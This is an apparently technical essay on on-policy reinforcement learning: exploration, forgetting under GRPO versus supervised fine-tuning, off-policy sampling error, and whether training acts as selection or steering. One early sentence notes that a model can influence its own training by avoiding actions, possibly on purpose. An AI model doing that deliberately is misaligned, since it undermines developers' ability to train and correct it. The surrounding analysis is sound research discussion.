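An on-policy learner can't reinforce an action it never takes. If a boat in the racing game CoastRunners happens to circle in a lagoon early in training and scores points there, the update makes circling more likely. The boat then rarely reaches the finish line, so training rarely reinforces finishing, even if finishing would earn more.

A stronger policy can be even harder to redirect. Suppose developers take a good chess program and train it further with a reward of 1 for marching its king unprotected into the enemy pawns, and 0 for everything else. Its earlier training taught it to avoid the positions that lead there, so it might make this march only once in a million games. A batch of 10,000 games would then have a 99 per cent chance of containing no reward, and without a reward there is no update. A model can therefore affect its own training by what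 it doesn't try, whether or not it aims to.

Rewards still select among the behaviors the policy tries. If the boat always circles once before it finishes, a reward for finishing also reinforces the circle. But if faster finishes earn more reward, runs with smaller circles have an advantage, and the circles should shrink. Random actions or a bonus for unfamiliar situations can also lead the policy to try a wider range of behaviors.

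### Forgetting

A policy that learns only from its own behaviour may also stay closer to that behaviour, which helps it keep useful skills it already has. Training on a new task often damages older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared GRPO, without a KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning on outside answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. For a fair comparison, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old skills. With GRPO, scores on older tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more on the old ones.

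*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Its supervised runs used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows results, in percentage points, for the two largest models. A negative loss means the other tasks improved on average.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss on other tasks | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss on other tasks |
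|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

GRPO differs from supervised training in more than its data source, so both groups tested other explanations for why it forgets less. Chen and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty mostly made no difference, and that a simpler policy gradient learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the science task. Two trained on the model's own answers and two on outside answers, and one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. The two on-policy methods forgot less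 than the other two, whether or not they used wrong answers.

Fresh data also reduce forgetting. When Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers that the models had written before training, forgetting was still severe. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. When the models instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, forgetting was mild or absent, so the data didn't have to be fresh at every update.

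### Why on-policy training might forget less

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that on-policy training finds a solution close to the starting policy. Suppose a model sees a picture of an even digit and any even number counts as correct. It answers "4" with probability 0.6, "2" with probability 0.2 and an odd number otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives "4" 75 per cent of the time and "2" 25 per cent. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is $\log(1/0.8) = 0.22$, the smallest possible for a policy that is always correct. A policy that matches a supervised dataset where every label is "2" is also always correct, but its divergence is $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$.

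Under certain conditions, the policy gradient provably converges to the closest correct policy, but not every noisy run does. In the equal-reward example, the starting policy is already optimal, so it is itself the closest correct policy. Without a baseline, sampling noise can still move the learner to 95 per cent A.

To test the idea, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones. The KL divergence from the starting network on the digit task explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in the parameters explained between 34 and 58 per cent. Networks forgot even less than with reinforcement learning when they were trained by supervised learning on the correct labels closest to the starting network's outputs. Using on-policy data is therefore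 only one way to keep a network close to its starting point.

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models. KL divergence explained 71 per cent of the variation in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, but Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27 per cent. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, despite a larger KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning model kept 72.5 per cent of the attention heads that mattered for the original model's science answers, against 59.0 per cent for the supervised one. However, they measured the divergence on the older tasks instead of the new one, and started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so this is not a direct test of the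 earlier claim.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions. Answers from outside the model contain many such tokens, and leaving them out of training nearly eliminated forgetting. The model's own answers rarely contain them, because it samples a token with a probability of 0.1 per cent only about once in a thousand tries. These tokens also cause the largest updates in supervised training, as the comparison with LUFFY showed.

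On-policy training can also cause forgetting when the target is far from the starting policy. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the policy was a mixture of an old skill and a new one. Reinforcement learning left the old skill largely intact when the new target was nearby, but damaged it when the target was far away.

### Whether better tuning removes the difference

Supervised training doesn't always cause forgetting. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, Nie (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Gentle supervised training raised its mathematics score from 44.8 to 51.2 per cent without lowering its average score on two other tests. On-policy reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score to 47.2 per cent and lowered the score on the other tests by 0.2 points. A deliberately harsh supervised run lowered the mathematics score to 42.0 per cent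 and the score on the other tests by 6.4 points.

The effect of supervised training also depends on how well the teacher matches the student. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised training on answers from a Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model. The supervised Qwen model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning on a set of difficult science questions outside its training.

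Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) raise the most direct objection in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, arguing that earlier comparisons often used settings that maximize the new skill but weaken old ones. On a tool-use task, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced supervised training's score on the new task by 1.0 points but preserved 9.3 points on older ones. When they repeated Chen and colleagues' general-knowledge experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different settings, supervised training matched GRPO's score on the new task and lost essentially nothing elsewhere.

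Most of the other comparisons used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is given a demonstration. On science questions, supervised training gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. On a law exam, the figures were 23.3 gained and 9.9 lost for supervised training, and 26.7 gained and 5.4 lost for self-distillation. Self-distillation tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but it also caused a lot of forgetting at the highest ones.

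Poor tuning therefore explains some of the largest reported gaps. It explains Shenfeld and colleagues' results less convincingly, because they compared the best trade-offs from many settings. Their search may still have missed the gentlest settings, though. On-policy data seem to make it easier to learn without forgetting, but careful supervised training can sometimes do as well.

### How on-policy the data really are

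Much of what people call on-policy training is only approximately on-policy. Suppose PPO collects 2,048 steps of play, splits them into 32 minibatches and goes through them all ten times. It makes 320 updates, and only the first uses data from the current policy. For language models, a mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer can make even the first update slightly off-policy.

A batch can also misrepresent the policy that produced it. Corrado and Hanna (2023), in *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, call this sampling error. In their example, a policy picks two actions, worth 20 and 15, equally often. If a batch of ten contains the better action only four times, the totals are 80 for the better action and 90 for the worse, so the update moves the policy in the wrong direction, as it did for the earlier batch of one A and three Bs. This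 happens in 38 per cent of batches of ten and about 7 per cent of batches of 100.

Subtracting the average of 17.5 would remove the problem in this example, because every batch would then favour the better action. Sampling error can still matter in longer tasks, where it also changes how often each situation appears.

Larger batches reduce sampling error, but off-policy sampling can do so with less data. Suppose a policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the learner has taken one action four times and the other five times. If it samples the tenth action from its policy, the batch has an even chance of ending up unbalanced. If it deliberately takes the less common action, the batch matches the policy's proportions exactly, even though the last choice was off-policy.

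Corrado and Hanna's method, PROPS, applies this idea to tasks with too many situations to count. It starts with a copy of the learner and uses the copy to collect a small amount of data. It then adjusts the copy to make the recorded actions less likely, which raises the probability of actions that are too rare in the data. A clip and a KL penalty keep the copy close to the learner. After several rounds, the learner trains on the combined data, and the process starts again from a copy of the updated learner.

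One test of PROPS used a small grid with a goal worth 1 in one corner and a goal worth 0.5 in the opposite corner. The starting policy reached both equally often, so the true gradient pointed towards the better goal, but a gradient estimated from an unlucky batch could point towards the worse one. Ordinary on-policy sampling led to the better goal in about 77 per cent of 50 runs, and PROPS did so in all of them.

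Across six simulated robot tasks, PROPS matched PPO's final average performance with only 60 per cent of the training data. PROPS reused each batch once, which PPO normally doesn't do, but it also beat a version of PPO that reused data in the same way. Its advantage didn't last in every task, and PPO finished slightly ahead on a four-legged robot.

In the equal-reward example, balanced sampling would also stop the drift. If the learner waited until it had one A and one B before updating, the two changes would cancel and $p$ would stay at 0.50.

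## Whether selection and steering differ by degree

If fixed data corresponds to selection and self-generated data to steering, then the two would seem to differ by degree, since some training methods, such as those that use replay buffers or mix in expert data, fall between offline and on-policy. AI safety writers disagree about whether training is selection at all, partly because they use "selection" to mean different things.

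### Training as selection

Sam Ringer, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), argues that people misunderstand reinforcement learning when they picture a dog learning to sit for biscuits. The reward determines how gradient descent changes the parameters, but the policy never receives it. Ringer instead pictures a breeder who asks 100 dogs to sit and breeds only from those that do.

Ringer applies this to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained a policy on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the policy still ran right. This is puzzling if training made the policy want coins, but less so if rewards select policies by what they do, because a policy that heads for the coin and one that always runs right score the same on every training level.

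Ringer contrasts selection with incentives, so the argument shows that a trained policy need not pursue reward. It doesn't settle Demski's question of whether the algorithm that trains the policy works more like simulated annealing or a missile.

A finer-grained version of the view applies selection to parts of a network. If a robot's network contains a circuit that makes it grab nearby rubbish, and grabbing rubbish earns reward, training strengthens the circuit. One can then predict that circuits will grow if they cause behaviour that gets them reinforced. Defenders of this version accept that such predictions are less accurate if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, early penalties might stop a policy from trying a certain trick, so that it never discovers a subtler form that would earn more reward.

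The mathematics gives the selection view some support. Take again the policy that picks action A (reward 1) with probability $p$ and otherwise B (reward 0.5). For small steps, the natural policy gradient changes $p$ on average at a rate proportional to

$$p\,(r_A - \bar r),$$

where $r_A$ is the reward for A and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it for the share of a population that has some trait, with fitness in place of reward. The expression is 0.125 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.005 at $p = 0.01$. It is zero at $p = 0$, since selection can't spread a trait that no member of the population has.

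### One model and its neighbours

*Optimisation*, an essay that contrasts selection with prediction, classes gradient descent on Atari games as selective and AlphaZero, a program that trains on its own games, as mixed. One reader objected that gradient descent has no pool of candidates, no acceptance or rejection, and no real competition. Another replied that gradient descent selects among the possible small steps at each point by how fast each would lower the loss.

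Both views are partly right about the policy gradient. Rollouts compete, since GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group, but models don't, because only one setting of the parameters exists at a time. The algorithm selects among recorded answers and uses the result to update a single model.

Having one model instead of a population can change the outcome. Suppose a policy always does a task in a way that earns 0.9, although another way earns 1. In a population of 100 policies, a policy that earns 1 would soon replace those that earn 0.9. With a single policy trained by GRPO, every rollout scores the group average, so the policy doesn't change.

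Critics of the selection view also point out that training may be unlikely to produce a particular model even if that model would score well. If a glitch in the game StarCraft gave a million points for an exact sequence of 300 moves, a policy that exploited it would have the highest score, but training would practically never find it. Similarly, if two policies earn the same reward but small errors ruin one of them, gradient descent is less likely to reach the fragile one because nearby parameter settings score badly.

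The point about neighbouring models applies to fixed data too. *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues that gradient descent doesn't find the best possible network, and that reaching similar losses from different starting points is no evidence that it does. By analogy, rolling 1,000 dice gives a total near 3,500 every time, although the maximum is 6,000. The fact that gradient descent is local is therefore a reason to doubt that training searches through all possible models, but it doesn't distinguish offline from on-policy training.

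Dog breeding resembles AI training more closely than natural selection does in that a breeder chooses the tests, as AI developers do. But a breeder has to wait for useful variation to appear by chance, whereas gradient descent calculates how to change every parameter. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because the algorithm calculates how to make a recorded action more likely but depends on chance to produce a good action in the first place.

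### Whether the order of the data matters

If training picks the best model from a fixed set of candidates, the order of the data should hardly matter. *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* tentatively suggests that if the parameters move only a little in total, gradient descent comes close to picking the best model from the tangent space. The tangent space is the set of models one gets by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters. All the candidates are then present from the start, so each record has about the same effect whenever it arrives.

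The order of training records matters more when each record moves the parameter further. For example, a parameter starts at 0, one record pulls it towards 1, and another pulls it towards 3. If each record moves it 1 per cent of the remaining distance, it ends at 0.0399 when the pull towards 1 comes first and 0.0397 when it comes second. If each moves it half the remaining distance, it ends at 1.75 or 1.25 respectively.

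In online discussions, a proponent of this argument suggested that it may hold for language models and fail for reinforcement learning. There is good reason to expect it to fail there, because the argument compares two orders of the same records, but in reinforcement learning an early update changes which records are collected later. Two runs that begin with different batches soon have different data, so they can learn different policies even if order has no effect on a given set of records.

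The first half is less certain. When Sheng and colleagues trained a copy of a language model on the model's saved answers in reverse order, the copy ended at about its starting accuracy. The data were fixed, but the copy changed enough during training for the order of the answers to matter.

### Testing the criteria one at a time

Demski's criteria give different answers when one applies them to training data. Whether earlier choices change what later choices face is a matter of degree. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies a model in which a single number measures it. A video site predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. Each round of retraining then gives

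$$f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t,$$

where $f_t$ is the predicted watch time in round $t$, $s$ is the part due to the video's own quality, and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. An accidental error of one minute adds $\beta$ minutes to the next prediction, $\beta^2$ to the one after, and so on. With $\beta = 0$, the error has no effect on later predictions. With $\beta = 0.01$, it adds less than a second to the next one, and with $\beta = 0.5$, half a minute. If the predictions affect only a share $\alpha$ of the viewers, $\alpha\beta$ takes the place of $\beta$, and if the data are old, the effect arrives later.

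Experiments with language models cover a similar range. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 8,000 updates and refreshed the policy that generated its training answers every 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 updates, which gives between 1,000 and about 63 datasets. A separate experiment used one fixed pool of answers. The accuracy of the paper's own method, GGPO, stayed stable as the delay between refreshes grew, while another method, AGRO, lost accuracy at longer delays. Even the step from two datasets to one can be tiny. If the only refresh comes after update 7,999, the learner influences the data for only the last of the 8,000 updates.

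Demski counts natural selection as a clear case of selection, but its options aren't fixed either. Flowers and their pollinators evolve together, so the success of a flower's shape depends on how earlier generations of both evolved.

Whether training follows a single path doesn't depend on where the data come from. Gradient descent on a fixed dataset moves through one sequence of parameter settings, as do on-policy training and simulated annealing, which is Demski's example of selection. Unlike these methods, a missile can't go back. Someone with a saved network and a simulator can return to an earlier point in on-policy training and try again, but a website can't undo its users' reactions to last month's recommendations.

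Developers who can restart training can also select among whole runs. In one of the experiments by Chung and colleagues, 22 per cent of runs settled on the worse of two actions. Someone who made five such runs and kept the best would end up with the worse action only 0.05 per cent of the time. Choosing among the finished policies is selection, even though steering occurs within each run.

Whether only the final model matters depends on how people use the models. A company could train a model on a fixed dataset for a month and release each week's version to its users. Every version would then matter, even though none of them affected the training data. The same company could train another model on-policy in a simulator and use only the last version.

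### All-or-nothing properties and thresholds

The strongest argument for a difference in kind is that some properties of a feedback loop are all-or-nothing. In the coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model that ignores its effect on the coin, the endpoint of retraining, and the model that performs best on the data it produces all differ unless $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. A dataset collected in advance doesn't determine the endpoint of retraining, because that depends on how the coin would respond to untried models.

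Even a weak loop may have no objective that it minimizes. The earlier two-parameter spiral would still lack one if its feedback were 0.01 instead of 0.5.

Other loops have no endpoint. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) mentions doctors who intervene when a model predicts a risk above a fixed threshold. Suppose a patient's risk is 60 per cent without treatment and 30 per cent with it, and doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 50 per cent. A prediction of 60 per cent leads to treatment, which lowers the risk to 30, while a prediction of 30 per cent leads to no treatment, which leaves the risk at 60. No prediction in this loop is correct once doctors act on it, whereas any fixed set of patient records has an average risk that a model can learn.

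A small change of degree can produce this behaviour. If only a share $\alpha$ of doctors follow the model, a prediction above 50 per cent leads to an average risk of $60 - 30\alpha$ per cent. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the risk is 50.1 per cent, so a prediction of 50.1 is stable. With $\alpha = 0.34$, it is 49.8 per cent, and retraining makes the prediction alternate between 49.8 and 60 forever.

Hardt's video model has a threshold at $\beta = 1$. The table takes $s$ to be one minute.

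| Feedback $\beta$ | Stable prediction, in minutes | What remains of a one-minute error after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 1.01 | −100 | 1.22 |
| 1.1 | −10 | 6.73 |

Below the threshold, the effect of the starting model fades. Above it, errors grow, and the only prediction that retraining would leave unchanged is a negative watch time. Retraining from any other prediction moves further away from it.

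Finding a stable model also becomes sharply harder just above the threshold for guaranteed convergence. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an efficient algorithm exists if the convergence factor exceeds 1 by at most on the order of the fourth power of the permitted error. It also shows that the problem is already computationally hard when the excess is proportional to the error, even with a squared-error loss and data that respond linearly to the model, if there are many parameters and each must stay within fixed limits.

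### How close a weak loop stays to a fixed problem

The main reply is that an all-or-nothing property can have a negligible effect. In the coin example with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the three solutions are 0.2000, 0.2002 and 0.2004. In the spiral example with very small steps, a path that has covered 99 per cent of the distance to zero has turned through 132 degrees if the feedback is 0.5, but only 2.6 degrees if the feedback is 0.01. The second path is almost the straight line that gradient descent would follow with no feedback.

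Behaviour can change gradually across a threshold too. In Hardt's model, reducing an error to 1 per cent of its size takes 44 rounds at $\beta = 0.9$, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. After only 20 rounds, a loop just below the threshold would be hard to distinguish from one just above it.

The same may be true of the instability in asynchronous GRPO. Song and colleagues propose a feedback model in which a number between 0 and 1 measures how consistently the updates point in one direction. A gain $g$, proportional to the average lag times the learning rate, determines where this number settles. For one response curve they give as an example, the number falls to 0 when $g$ is below 1 and settles at $\sqrt{1 - 1/g^2}$ when $g$ is above 1, which is 0.14 at $g = 1.01$, 0.42 at $g = 1.1$ and 0.87 at $g = 2$. The eventual collapse can be sudden even though the drift behind it strengthens gradually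 as lag or learning rate increases.

The doctors' threshold lies at a share of one third, and the threshold in Hardt's model lies at $\beta = 1$. Loops on both sides of these thresholds produce some of their own data, so the thresholds separate mild feedback from strong feedback. Although the doctors' threshold is abrupt, with predictions beginning to alternate within two rounds, neither threshold is a reason to draw a line between fixed data and slightly self-generated data.

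Designers can also cross a threshold without changing the source of the data. Hardt adds a penalty of $\delta f^2$ for large predictions, which reduces the feedback factor from $\beta$ to $\beta/(1+\delta)$. With $\beta = 1.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the factor is 0.92, and retraining converges to 10 minutes for a video with $s = 1$. Predictions stay proportional to video quality, so the penalty doesn't change the ranking. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that stronger regularization can eliminate meaningful solutions in other problems.

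Training with a weak feedback loop between learner and data doesn't always stay close to training on fixed data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie near each other under certain conditions, but neither this result nor their convergence theorem covers neural networks. When training has several possible endpoints, even a slight influence on the data could lead a run to a different one. Random noise can also do this, with or without a feedback loop.

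### Describing a run afterwards

A more radical reply is that every finished run has trained on a fixed sequence of data, since replaying the saved batches exactly gives the same model. On this view, the loop between the learner and its data only explains where the batches came from.

The description is accurate, but it would also imply that heat-seeking missiles don't steer. If someone recorded one missile's fin movements and replayed them on a second missile in identical conditions, the second would also hit the target. If the target turned the other way, the second missile would miss, whereas one guided by heat could still follow the target.

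The equivalent question for training is whether another learner would have received the same sequence. In the earlier on-policy run, the learner happened to pick A ten times in a row, although B was equally good. A copy of the starting policy trained on those ten records would end up with the same preference for A. But if the first action had been B, the run would probably have contained many more Bs. With a fixed dataset, the first update would not have changed the later records.

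This test separates some influence from none, so the after-the-fact description doesn't make the two equivalent. It also measures how much influence there is. If a tenth of each batch comes from the learner and the rest from a fixed source, at least nine tenths of the records would be the same for any other learner. A run where the learner has that little influence is usually closer to offline than to on-policy training, unless it is near a jump or a fork between endpoints.

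The answer also depends on how early the imagined change to the learner occurs. Changing an offline learner halfway through a run leaves its dataset the same, but a different starting model might have produced a different dataset. Over several generations of models, even ordinary training on text can be a loop, since the text may include earlier models' output. Hardt analyses such loops as repeated training on mixtures of real and model-generated data, and works out when the first model's influence disappears.
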